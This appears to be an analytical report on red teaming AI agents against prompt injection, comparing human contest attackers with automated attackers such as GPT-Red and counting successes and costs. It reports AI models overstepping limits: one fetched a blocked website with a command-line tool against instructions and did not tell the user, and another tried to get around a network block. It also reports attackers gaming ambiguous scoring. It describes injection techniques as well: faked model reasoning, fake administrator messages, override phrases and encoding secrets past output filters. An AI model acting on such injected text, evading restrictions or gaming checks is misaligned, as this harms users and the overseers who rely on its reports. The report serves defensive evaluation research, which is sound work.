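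The large number of emails probably made Fiu harder to fool. After a few hundred attacks it began skipping emails that looked like injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Some people wrote to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News, and it treated at least one of these messages as a possible attempt to build rapport. An ordinary assistant would receive one malicious email among many harmless ones and would have no reason to be on guard.

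An agent that skips suspicious mail may also skip mail its owner needs. The account includes no test of whether Fiu could still do ordinary work, so part of its resistance may have made it less useful.

Irarrázaval concludes that simple instructions work, but he also writes that the choice of Opus 4.6 is probably why nobody succeeded. He didn't run the challenge without the instructions or with a weaker model, so the results can't show whether the instructions or the model stopped the attacks. The model is the more likely explanation, since added instructions gave little protection when Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

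The challenge also covered only one secret and one way for text to reach the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted attacks in most of the Arena's scenarios, but people broke it in 13. A model with weaknesses elsewhere would therefore often withstand attacks on a single target.

### Routes that a fixed scenario leaves out

Injections have also worked against products in everyday use. Dziemian and colleagues cite several reports from 2024 and 2025, four of them by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Unlike contest entrants, someone attacking a product has to find out which outside text the agent reads, which tools it has, and how information could leave.

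Fiu's instructions suggest how many routes an attack can take. They told it never to reveal credentials, change its own files, run commands or send data to outside addresses because of something in an email. An email that persuaded Fiu to change its own files might do no visible harm until the agent read those files again days later. A test that ends after one turn and checks for one harmful action would record that attack as unsuccessful.

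Agents sometimes find unexpected ways around restrictions without any attacker. While monitoring its internal use of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a case where the approved tool could not open a website, so the model fetched it with a command-line program, against clear instructions, and did not tell the user. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 trying to get around a network block during evaluations by encoding web addresses differently or using mirror sites, and some of these attempts worked.

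Neither case was a prompt injection, but both are relevant to testing defenses against it. A test that monitored only the approved tool would have recorded the website as unreachable. An attacker who knew about the second route could try to make the agent send data out through it. A person exploring the product is more likely to notice such a route than a program that rewrites text for a fixed goal.

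### What companies and researchers leave out

Developers disclose very different amounts about these tests. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 includes scores on injection benchmarks but does not separate them by type of agent or show how they change with repeated attempts. The earlier GPT-5 card described more than 5,000 hours of red teaming by over 400 outside testers, which measures effort, not how often the testers succeeded. Google's card for Gemini 3 claims greater resistance than earlier models but gives no absolute success rates by type of agent.

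Even published numbers may not be comparable. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's 31.5 percent for browser attacks with another developer's score of 0.963. The second figure measures resistance to known attacks in one setting, so the two can't be compared directly. A company that publishes only its results on the easier test will look safer than one that publishes both, which gives developers a reason to keep the results of their hardest human tests private.

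Anthropic publishes some unflattering results. VentureBeat notes that the company reported worse coding results for Opus 4.8 than for the previous model. However, Anthropic designs the browser test, selects the environments and decides which safeguards to switch on, and readers can't check whether it ran other tests that it didn't report.

Reports by outside researchers have the opposite bias. People publish the attack that worked and rarely count the ones that didn't, so a reader learns that a flaw existed but not how long it took to find. Irarrázaval's challenge is unusual in counting the failures, but its public log shows only the sender and time of each email, so outsiders can't judge from it how many of the 6,000 attempts were serious.

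## AI attackers and people on the same scenarios

Anthropic's system cards report results for people and an automated attacker on different scenarios, so they can't show which is stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI published a comparison of people and its attacker model, GPT-Red, on the same scenarios, taken from Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of the scenarios and people in 13 percent.

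GPT-Red is clearly a strong attacker, but the 13 percent probably comes from rerunning texts that people wrote months earlier, mostly for other models. If so, it is a poor measure of what people could have done with the same chance to test and revise as GPT-Red had.

### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Wallace and colleagues trained it by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an attacker and several defender models learn at the same time. Each round has six steps:

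1. The software picks a task, such as searching the web or fixing code, and a defender model to carry it out.
2. It picks one place where the attacker can write, and a harmful goal, such as deleting a directory or sending out a secret key.
3. The attacker receives some information about the task and tries out texts on the defender.
4. The attacker submits one final text, and only this text counts.
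5. The software checks that the text follows the rules. If it does, the software inserts it and lets the defender continue.
6. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful action happens, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. Training then adjusts both models.

Once the defenders learn to resist one kind of attack, that attack stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. The attacker's success rate fell each time this happened and recovered when it found a new kind of attack. Early in training, the attacker ordered the defender to ignore its previous instructions, and more elaborate attacks appeared later.

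When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against only one defender, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When they trained one against nine fixed defenders, the texts that broke one model did not always work on the others, which suggests that the attacker was exploiting weaknesses specific to each model. Attackers trained against fixed defenders also did worse on unfamiliar models than attackers whose defenders were trained alongside them.

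### Trying out texts before submitting one

GPT-Red works by trial and error, much as a person does. It has a terminal, where it can write files and run code, and a tool that sends a draft to the defender and returns what the defender did. The tool often also returns comments from judge models and the probabilities the defender assigned to its words. GPT-Red can then edit the draft and send it again.

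GPT-Red can also test drafts in bulk. In one example, it wrote a short program that ran five versions of a text five times each, then submitted one of the four that worked every time. In another, it found a PIN the defender was guarding by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. A person could do both, but few competitors would write a program for each scenario.

Wallace and colleagues measured how much revising helps an untrained attacker model. Given the same number of queries, the model either wrote independent texts or could read each result before writing the next. Revising succeeded more often, and the gap widened with more queries.

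GPT-Red is allowed to change one tool result or a few unimportant files, but not the files where users keep standing instructions for a coding agent. Sometimes its text must match the format of the original tool result or stay under a length limit. Programs and language models reject texts that break these rules, because otherwise GPT-Red could earn rewards by changing things a real attacker could not reach.

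These checks don't remove every doubtful success. In one direct-injection task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring software counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attacker models commonly exploited ambiguous cases like this. Some people in Gray Swan's 2025 challenge also fooled the judges instead of the agent.

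### 84 percent against 13 percent

To compare AI attackers with people, Wallace and colleagues took Arena scenarios, removed the text a person had written, and had a model write a replacement. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-5.1 was the defender throughout.

| Attacker | Trial queries against GPT-5.1 | Success |
|---|---|---|
| People | Some, during the 2025 contest | 13% |
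| GPT-5.5, prompted to attack | None | About the same as people |
| GPT-5.5, prompted to attack | Yes | Much higher than people |
| GPT-Red | Yes | 84% |

GPT-5.5 improved a great deal when it could test its texts, even without special training as an attacker. Training improved results further. GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of trial queries, and it tended to use more queries.

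### What the 13 percent counts

The paper calls the measure an average attack success rate. OpenAI's page about GPT-Red describes it as success "on 84% of scenarios", compared with 13 percent for people. Neither description explains how OpenAI calculated the human figure, but the Arena results rule out two possibilities.

It can't be the per-attempt success rate in the contest, because the highest rate among the 13 models was 8.5 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

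It can't be scenario coverage either. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, and they kept 109 against GPT-5.1, so people must have broken it in at least 13 of the main contest's 37 scenarios, or 35 percent.

OpenAI most likely reran the recorded attacks, though neither team confirms this. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed all 2,679 of their recorded attacks, 2.5 percent worked on Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, and the GPT models were among the more resistant. A rate of 13 percent for GPT-5.1 would be consistent with those results. A rerun would also match the paper's description of a data set of scenarios that already include human attacks.

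One other candidate is the success rate of judged submissions in the arena, where competitors could test a text privately before asking for it to be judged. Across all 13 models, 8,648 of the 67,634 judged submissions succeeded (12.8 percent), but OpenAI's comparison used only GPT-5.1.

If the 13 percent comes from a rerun, it measures how often old attack texts succeed. Only 109 of the 2,679 recorded attacks (4 percent) came from successes against GPT-5.1. GPT-Red wrote a new text for each case and could test it on GPT-5.1 first, so the comparison would be between an adaptive attacker and a large set of static attacks. The result for GPT-5.5 without trial queries supports this reading, since a skilled person with time to experiment should do better than a model writing one text without feedback.

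### A fairer estimate of the crowd

The share of scenarios that people broke would be a better figure to compare with the 84 percent. People broke 13 scenarios on GPT-5.1, at least 35 percent of those they attacked. The true share is probably higher because GPT-5.1 joined only for the second of the contest's two main waves. If the waves had equal numbers of scenarios and people attacked GPT-5.1 only on those in the second, the share would be about 70 percent. GPT-5.1 also received fewer attempts than any other model.

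This narrows the gap, but it doesn't show that people were as good as GPT-Red. Coverage pools the attempts of everyone who tried, while GPT-Red worked alone and submitted one text per case. It was probably a much better attacker than the typical competitor.

OpenAI reports only an average for people, so we don't know how the AI attacker compares with the best competitors. In the AgentDojo contest, only one person beat the search algorithm, and an average over individuals would have hidden that result.

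OpenAI also built the attacker, supplied the defender and ran the test on its own copy of the Arena. Outsiders can't repeat the test, since Damianakis and Psounis found no public code for GPT-Red when choosing attackers to compare. GPT-Red probably didn't train against GPT-5.1, because Wallace and colleagues describe versions up to GPT-5.2 as held out, but it did train against closely related models. Wallace and colleagues give no results for the Claude models, which had resisted human attackers best in the Arena.

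### What the scenarios left for people to do

Wallace and colleagues write in a footnote that GPT-Red is not better than people in every respect, because people may "find novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red."

Each Arena scenario fixed the user's task, the location of the injected text and the harmful action, so the attacker only had to write the text. The comparison therefore did not measure the exploration that an attack on a real product also requires.

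GPT-Red has succeeded outside prepared scenarios, against Vendy, an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practice on. It then made the live agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Its message falsely marked the sender as a trusted administrator.

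This case is good evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work on a real system. But people still chose the target, described it, supplied the simulation and set the three goals. OpenAI reports no attempt by a person on the same agent, so we can't tell from this case whether GPT-Red did better than a person would have.

### Why the 2025 study found the opposite

Nine months earlier, people had broken all 29 shared scenarios in the AgentDojo study, while the search algorithm broke 69 percent. Milad Nasr, that study's first author, is also an author of the GPT-Red paper. The apparent contradiction between the two results comes from their different attackers and measures.

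| | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacker | Search that prompts a model for new texts | Model trained to attack, with trial queries |
| Its success | 69% | 84% |
| Human measure | Scenarios broken by anyone in the contest | Probably the average success of recorded texts |
| Human success | 100% | 13% |
| Defender | Several models, with added defenses | GPT-5.1 |

The comparison depends most on how human performance is measured. A crowd can break every scenario even though most of its attempts fail. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro behind MELON, for example, only 0.4 percent of people's attempts succeeded. Judged by their average attempt, people would have looked weak in 2025 too.

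The automated attackers also improved between the two studies. With only a prompt and some trial queries, GPT-5.5 did much better than the recorded human attacks, so part of the gain came from a more capable underlying model.

Neither study gave skilled people and a trained attacker the same scenarios, defender and number of queries. A test of whether people could break the 16 percent of cases where GPT-Red failed would be especially useful, but nobody has reported one.

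### An attack that both people and GPT-Red found

One of GPT-Red's most effective attacks imitates the defender's reasoning. The planted text reads like the notes a model writes to itself before it acts, cites an invented policy, and concludes that the harmful action is required. In an example from the paper, the defender treated this reasoning as its own and ran the harmful command.

OpenAI says an early version of GPT-Red discovered this kind of attack, and that it succeeded against GPT-5.1 up to 95 percent of the time or more. Wallace and colleagues say the attack was new when GPT-Red discovered it, but note that Ye and colleagues found it independently in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Arena competitors were already using the idea in late 2025, in about 13,900 attempts, and it was their most successful strategy. OpenAI gives no date for GPT-Red's discovery, so it's unclear who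 found it first.

People succeeded with faked reasoning in only 4.3 percent of attempts, but that rate covers all 13 models and includes beginners' failures. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the recorded attacks, those using faked reasoning worked 27 percent of the time, slightly less often than three other strategies. The researchers suggest that models differ in how their reasoning looks. If so, an attacker that can see how a defender responds and match its style has an advantage over anyone reusing a fixed text.

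The overlap is modest evidence that trained attackers and people find some of the same weaknesses. It doesn't show that GPT-Red finds all the weaknesses people do, because this attack drew attention for working so well.

### A defender trained on its attacker

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When GPT-Red then attacked GPT-5.6 on the Arena scenarios, it succeeded less than 4 percent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

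These figures show that the training worked against GPT-Red. They are weaker evidence about other attackers, because GPT-5.6 had learned from the same attacker that tested it. Wallace and colleagues partly address this by keeping the strongest attacks and some whole types of task out of training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the time, so it was much less protected against attacks unlike those it had trained on.

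GPT-5.6 also blocked the attacks people had recorded in the 2025 Arena. But on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differ too much to compare this rate directly with GPT-Red's, but a developer who tested only with GPT-Red would probably have overestimated the model's resistance.

### Many successes from a few techniques

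An automated attacker can find thousands of working texts that all use the same trick. OpenAI had acknowledged in an earlier post on red teaming that automated red teamers "often repeat known attack strategies" or produce new attacks that don't work. GPT-Red's developers also saw narrow attacks with a single defender.

*PIPETTE* (2026), a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, tested how this affects a defense. It examined "purple-teaming", in which developers retrain the defended model on an automated attacker's successes. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports the results. The researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's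 successes and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had been trained on.

| Tool | Practice tasks broken | Successful attacks collected | Retrained model hijacked, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%) |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 11 of 40 tasks (27.5%) |

PISmith was a stronger attacker than RL-Hammer by the usual measures, but training on its attacks produced a weaker defense. The researchers think this was partly because both tools kept reusing a few tricks. The tools' checks for variety compared only wording, and RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

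The test is small, and a difference of eight tasks in 40 could be due to chance, though the same pattern appeared in three of the researchers' four set-ups, which makes that less likely. They chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. They don't claim that lack of variety was the only cause, and they had not checked their automatic grading of techniques against human judgment.

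Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar result from another team. Adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training data raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7 to 30.7 percent. Extra training data can therefore make a model more vulnerable if the examples are too similar.

### AutoPI's count of techniques

Damianakis and Psounis designed AutoPI to find different kinds of attack. It works through a published list of 34 injection techniques, divided into 132 narrower ones. For each of the 132, a language model writes a short text for the scenario. If the text fails, the same model judges why and rewrites it. AutoPI's other mode keeps rewriting one known text.

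The table compares both modes with two other attackers on AgentDojo, where the agent runs on Qwen3.6-35B. Climbing the Hill trains its attacker model with reinforcement learning, and PIMiner builds a library of strategies before it attacks. The success rates come from runs with roughly equal computing budgets, but the technique counts for the other two attackers come from longer runs.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked at least once |
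|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, rewriting a known text | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's list mode but used far fewer techniques. More than 99 percent of its successful texts claimed some kind of authority. A filter trained to recognize such claims might stop nearly all of these texts but miss attacks that use other techniques.

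The table exaggerates AutoPI's advantage somewhat, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the same list that Damianakis and Psounis use to count techniques. When they compared equal numbers of successes, its lead over PIMiner shrank, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. On a measure of variety that doesn't use the list, PIMiner did as well or better across all scenarios.

An attacker that is free to choose its techniques can miss ones that would have worked. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google's finding that Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60 percent of scenarios at 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use a single technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36 percent. The unrestricted attacker could have used that technique but evidently didn't use it often or well enough.

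None of these comparisons included people, so they don't show that people are more varied. The Arena gives some indirect evidence that they are, since all 27 strategies that competitors used had some success. But individuals also repeat themselves, as the person who wrote the 63 near-identical texts did. A crowd's variety probably comes mostly from its size, and running several different automated attackers may provide some of the same benefit. Together, the three programs that Damianakis and Psounis compared with AutoPI covered 28 of the 34 techniques.

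### An attacker that keeps going

Programs are also more persistent than people. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the April 2026 study in which only output filtering held, ran its attacker for up to 500 rounds of ten texts each. The attacker tried to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions. It kept the five best texts from each round, rewrote them, and mixed in strategies it had rarely used. Gemini 2.5 Pro powered both the attacker and the chatbot.

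The table shows when each defense first suffered a severe leak, meaning a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

| Defense | Round of first severe leak | Attacks by the end of that round |
|---|---|---|
| Filter on incoming text | 39 | 390 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 | 490 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 | 840 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 | 2,470 |
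| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 | 2,770 |

In each case the attacker achieved almost nothing for a long time and then suddenly got nearly everything. With a limit of 800 queries, as in the AgentDojo search, the last three defenses would have finished the test without a severe leak. The jump might come at a quite different round in a second run, because the researchers repeated the long runs only for the two set-ups with output filtering.

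One result doesn't fit the study's conclusion that every defense relying on the model eventually broke. The researchers combined all the defenses except the output filter and attacked that setup 5,000 times. The worst leak scored 0.10, and leaking a single full secret would have scored 0.30, so no secret got out in full. Combining defenses that each failed alone gave much better protection than the abstract suggests.

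The result of zero leaks with output filtering is also less certain than it looks. The filter blocked replies containing text from the chatbot's instructions, and the scoring software checked for the same text. If the attacker had persuaded the chatbot to encode a secret, both would have missed it. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. Most of them work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

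People had already found this route in the 2024 SaTML contest, where entrants got past output filters by having GPT-3.5 disguise the secret. No people attacked the chatbot in the April 2026 study, but someone familiar with that contest would probably have tried it early.

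## How much the result depends on who attacks

Studies that compare human attackers with automated ones usually give one figure for all the humans, as if they were a single kind of attacker. In the contests, a small minority of participants made most of the attempts and wrote the most reusable attacks. A test with ten people can therefore give a very different result from one with 500, or from one with ten other people.

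### A few people do most of the attacking

The 50 most active of the 464 people in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena made about 88 percent of all attempts and, according to Dziemian and colleagues, about the same share of successful attacks. The top 50 averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 80 attempts and two or three successes for the other 414.

The top 50 attackers' attempts worked about as often as everyone else's, so their larger number of successes is better evidence of persistence than of skill. Still, the 50 people with the most successes may not be the 50 with the most attempts, and practiced attackers may have spent more time on the hardest models, which would hide a difference in skill. Many of the attempts probably reused the same texts. The contest had about 500 combinations of model and scenario, so 4,800 attempts is equivalent to trying nine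 or ten texts on every combination.

The result still depended on those 50 people. The 464 entrants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, with about 60 successful attacks. If the top 50 also accounted for 88 percent of those, the other 414 people had about seven successes, in at most seven scenarios. Without the top 50, the contest would still have had 414 entrants, but it might have reported that they broke this model in 19 percent of scenarios or fewer, instead of 35 percent.

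Differences in skill are easier to see in the Arena's five groups of reusable templates. Four people each wrote one of the four groups that worked in the most scenarios, while nine people contributed to the fifth, which worked in only three.

The success curves for Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rise sharply at about the time such templates appeared, so one entrant's idea could change a model's overall attack success rate. The organizers caution that entrants may have written similar templates because they already knew the same techniques. In that case, someone else might have supplied the best template had its author not taken part.

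The 2025 Agent Red Teaming challenge had a longer list of strong attackers. Five people tied for first with 924 different successes each, the sixth had 910, and the tenth had 835. The average entrant had about 31, counting repeats. Gray Swan paid prizes to 161 of almost 2,000 people.

The contest run by HackerOne and Hack The Box gives clearer evidence that skill matters, because all players had the same 11 challenges. Players with at least ten solves did far better on the final challenge than the rest, and differences in effort or time explain only part of the gap. Bozdemir and colleagues report that 47 of the 93 players with fewer than ten solves never opened the final challenge, and that only one of the 46 who did solved it.

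### How two honest teams can disagree

In an invented example, one person in 20 is skilled and has a 30 percent chance of breaking a given scenario. Everyone else has a 0.5 percent chance. If each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

because each try fails with probability 1 − p, and the scenario survives only if all n tries fail. A person chosen at random succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.005, or just under 2 percent. Five such people therefore have a 9.5 percent chance of breaking the scenario. The table gives the chance for other groups.

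| Attackers | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 people chosen at random | 9.5% |
| 20 people chosen at random | 33% |
| 100 people chosen at random | 86% |
| 500 people chosen at random | more than 99.9% |
| 5 skilled people | 83% |

A company that hires five testers at random will probably report that the defense held, while a contest organizer with 500 entrants will almost certainly report that it failed, though neither has made a mistake. Even two teams of five would disagree about 17 percent of the time. Choosing the right people can matter more than adding people, since five skilled attackers do about as well as 90 chosen at random.

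Adding scenarios doesn't make the result depend less on who attacks if the same people are skilled in all of them. About 77 percent of random five-person teams contain no skilled member. Over 20 scenarios, such a team would usually break none or one, while a team with one skilled member would break about six. A developer who received only the number of broken scenarios couldn't tell whether a low number came from a strong defense or an unskilled team.

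Real attackers are probably more specialized than those in this example. In the Arena, the three strategies that worked best were different for agents that use tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a computer, with only one strategy on all three lists. Someone who is excellent at attacking coding agents may be only average at attacking an email assistant, so a team needs varied experience as well as talent.

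### The formula against published results

The formula overestimates what real crowds achieve. For Claude Opus 4.5 in the Arena, it predicts scenario coverage of 80 percent, but people reached 35 percent. The 324 real attempts per scenario achieved the coverage that the formula predicts for about 86 independent ones.

The error from treating attempts as independent grows with the number of attempts. On the older set of recorded attacks for which The Decoder gave figures, a single attack succeeded against the same model 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The actual rates were 33.6 and 63 percent.

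One cause is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance per attempt in one scenario and no chance in another. Using the average of 0.5 percent, the formula predicts 80 percent coverage after 324 tries at each. But the attackers almost certainly break the first scenario and never break the second, so coverage ends up close to 50 percent.

Uneven effort has a similar effect. If two equally difficult scenarios receive 600 and 48 attempts instead of 324 each, expected coverage falls from 80 to 58 percent, because most of the extra attempts go to a scenario that somebody would have broken anyway. This kind of clustering happened with Opus 4.5. The organizers kept at most nine successful attacks per scenario, which left only 44 of roughly 60, so at least one scenario must have had more than nine.

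Attempts also depend on each other, since people reuse their own ideas. If people try each idea four times with small changes, and the four versions succeed or fail together, then 324 attempts contain only 81 separate ideas. At a 0.5 percent chance per idea, the formula predicts coverage of 33 percent, close to what happened. The number four is made up, but a modest amount of reuse like this could account for the whole gap. The published totals aren't detailed enough to separate the effect of reuse from the effects of difficulty and uneven effort.

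A developer who knows that 0.5 percent of attempts succeed might calculate that 600 attempts per scenario give a 95 percent chance of finding a weakness wherever one exists. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that the real chance would be much lower, particularly in the harder scenarios, which the developer most needs to learn about.

### Contest rules that change the result

Prizes influence what people try. In the AgentDojo contest, Nasr and colleagues paid $200 for the shortest working text on each challenge, and a competitor could take the prize from someone else by finding a shorter one. The prize was probably a stronger reason to keep trimming than the points, since a 500-token text still earned 4,500 of the 5,000 points. It also discouraged attacks that need a lot of text, such as imitating a long official document.

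The 2025 challenge had prizes for the total number of successes, for speed, for being the first to break a particular model in a particular scenario, and for newcomers. A prize for the total encourages entrants to reuse a template everywhere, while a prize for being first encourages them to try scenarios that nobody has broken. The entrant who finished fourth overall won about $9,300, more than the $7,300 won by the first-place entrant.

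People also improve during a contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge near the end, and 2.50 percent of attempts on it succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that the late start may have inflated this rate, presumably because entrants had already had weeks to practice and collect attacks that worked. The late start also meant fewer attempts, about 14,000 on o3 compared with 81,000 on o1. Fewer attempts would normally mean successful attacks in fewer scenarios, but people still broke o3 in every scenario.

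Hiding model names makes the comparison fairer, because competitors can't avoid models with a reputation for being difficult. But a real attacker often knows which model a product uses and can tailor attacks to it, while competitors have to guess or find out by experiment. The results with MELON suggest that not knowing the defense is a similar handicap.

Repeated submissions mainly distort the per-attempt success rate. If ten people make 1,000 attempts and 50 succeed, the rate is 5 percent. If another entrant's script then submits a useless text 4,000 times, the rate falls to 1 percent, although the defense is no stronger. Removing exact duplicates, as the Arena's organizers did, would not remove submissions from a script that changed one character each time.

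The instructions that organizers give may also matter. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which used human attackers. The instructions and conditions varied along 13 dimensions. For example, time limits ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals.

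The researchers then rewrote the instructions from five exercises done by people, producing 45 versions that differed in which harm they named and how precisely. They gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models in total. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they explicitly defined the harm.

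This is only indirect evidence about human prompt injection, because the attacker was a model trying to elicit harmful content. People may be less sensitive to wording than models. But people who read example attacks probably also start from those examples, so two equally skilled teams with different briefings could get different results.

### Several testers on one system

The most direct way to measure how much results depend on the attackers is to give several independent red teams the same defended system and compare their reports. A search of recent preprints found no such study for prompt injection. The closest evidence comes from penetration testing, in which security professionals attack a computer network with its owner's permission.

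In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. All ten had the same written instructions and the same kind of computer, and the researchers asked them to work for at least ten hours. Each professional found between 3 and 13 valid flaws. Together they found 49 different ones, so the most successful professional found only about a quarter of the total.

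The ten testers' findings overlapped very little. Their individual results add up to 69 valid reports of 49 different flaws. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, which accounts for at least 12 reports and leaves at most 57 for the other 47 flaws. At least 37 flaws must therefore have been found by only one tester each. With so many flaws found only once, an eleventh tester would probably have found more.

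All ten testers found at least one critical flaw, so any one of them would have told the university that its network was insecure, but they disagreed on almost all the details. Human tests of prompt injection may follow the same pattern. One good attacker may be enough to show that a weak defense fails, but the list of ways it fails depends heavily on who attacks it. Few people succeed against a strong defense, so whether a test finds any failure may also depend on the attacker.

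The professionals' active working time did not correlate with their success. But Lin and colleagues measured active time by typing, which misses time when their automated scans were running, and ten people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing* suggests that how testers divide their time matters. A creative tester can spend so long on one unusual flaw that too little time is left to cover the rest of the system.

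The professionals probably disagreed partly because the network was large enough for ten people to look in ten different places. A prompt injection scenario gives attackers fewer options, so teams should agree more often than the professionals did. Testing a whole product is more like testing the network, because attackers must find their own way in.

AI attackers vary as well. Lin and colleagues ran two versions of their AI agent, ARTEMIS, that used the same software with different models. Each reported 11 flaws, but 82 percent of one version's reports were valid, compared with 55 percent of the other's. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by AI models on one unchanging target. Gemini Flash-Lite fully compromised it in 85 percent of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56 percent. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs.

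A single run of GPT-4o-mini could easily have either succeeded or failed. Separate runs of a program on the same target are close to independent, so the formula is more reliable here than for a crowd. Three runs would include at least one success about 91 percent of the time.

### Bug bounties and the number of participants

Bug bounties have a longer record than prompt injection contests and give some evidence on what additional people contribute. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne. The number of bugs found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers, with twice as many researchers finding about 2.1 times as many bugs.

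Each researcher, by contrast, could expect to find only a limited number of bugs in any one program. In the model that Maillart and colleagues use, every discovery multiplies the researcher's chance of finding another by a constant factor below one. If that factor were 0.8, a researcher would find five bugs on average. Larger programs therefore found more bugs mainly because more people took part, which fits the theory that people with different skills and habits find bugs that others miss. The professionals on the university network showed the same pattern.

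The figure of 2.1 doesn't mean a company could double its discoveries by recruiting twice as many people. Software with many bugs, or a program that pays well, attracts more researchers, and the study can't separate this from the effect of having more researchers.

The rate of discoveries also fell after a program's launch, roughly in inverse proportion to time raised to the power of 0.4, so the rate after 16 weeks would be about a third of the rate after one week. Successes in the Arena did not slow like this, probably because a reworded attack counted as a new success there, while a bounty program usually pays for a flaw only once. Scenario coverage in a long contest would probably slow down over time, as bug discoveries do.

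Bug reports slowed partly because researchers left for newly launched bug bounty programs, even though later bugs paid more on average. A company that sees few reports in its second year may have a safer product, or it may have lost its best attackers to a competitor. Similarly, if many people attacked a defense when it was new and nobody has reported breaking it since, the defense may be strong, or its best attackers may have moved on.

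### One person or the whole crowd

The gap between one person and the crowd varies by contest. The best individual in the AgentDojo comparison broke 75 percent of the scenarios that the crowd broke. In the 2025 challenge, even the tenth-ranked entrant had 835 different successes, or about 86 percent of the 968 combinations of model and scenario.

A single run of a program is most like one person making a similar number of attempts, while a set of independent runs is more like a crowd. For a finer comparison, an organizer could use contest logs to draw random groups of five, 20 or 100 entrants, count the scenarios each group broke, and see how large a group must be to break as many as the program.

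A developer should choose among these figures based on who is likely to attack. An internal tool that few outsiders can reach may face one or two people of ordinary skill, so the figure for a typical individual is a reasonable guide. A public assistant is open to anyone, including the few people who write the best templates.

Attackers can also copy each other. Once a text like the Arena's simulation template is public, an unskilled person can use it to gain some of the best attacker's ability. The gain is limited because recorded attacks often fail when repeated and developers train their models to resist them.

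## What human red teaming costs

A developer who wants a strong human test has to find skilled people or a large crowd and keep them interested. Contest organizers usually publish only the prize money, which understates the full cost. They also need working scenarios, model usage, judges and several weeks, and most of the attackers' time is unpaid.

### What the prizes bought

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena offered $40,000 for 41 scenarios, or about $980 per scenario. Its entrants produced 8,648 successful attacks, so the prizes averaged less than $5 per success. The AgentDojo contest offered $20,000 for 40 challenges, or $500 per challenge. These unit costs and the ones in the table are calculated from published totals, not reported by the organizers.

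| Contest | Prize pool | Per participant | Per scenario | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming challenge, 2025 | $171,800 | $86 | $3,900 | 10 cents | $2.80 |
| Arena, late 2025 | $40,000 | $86 | $980 | 15 cents | $4.60 |
| AgentDojo contest, 2025 | $20,000 | under $40 | $500 | not published | not published |
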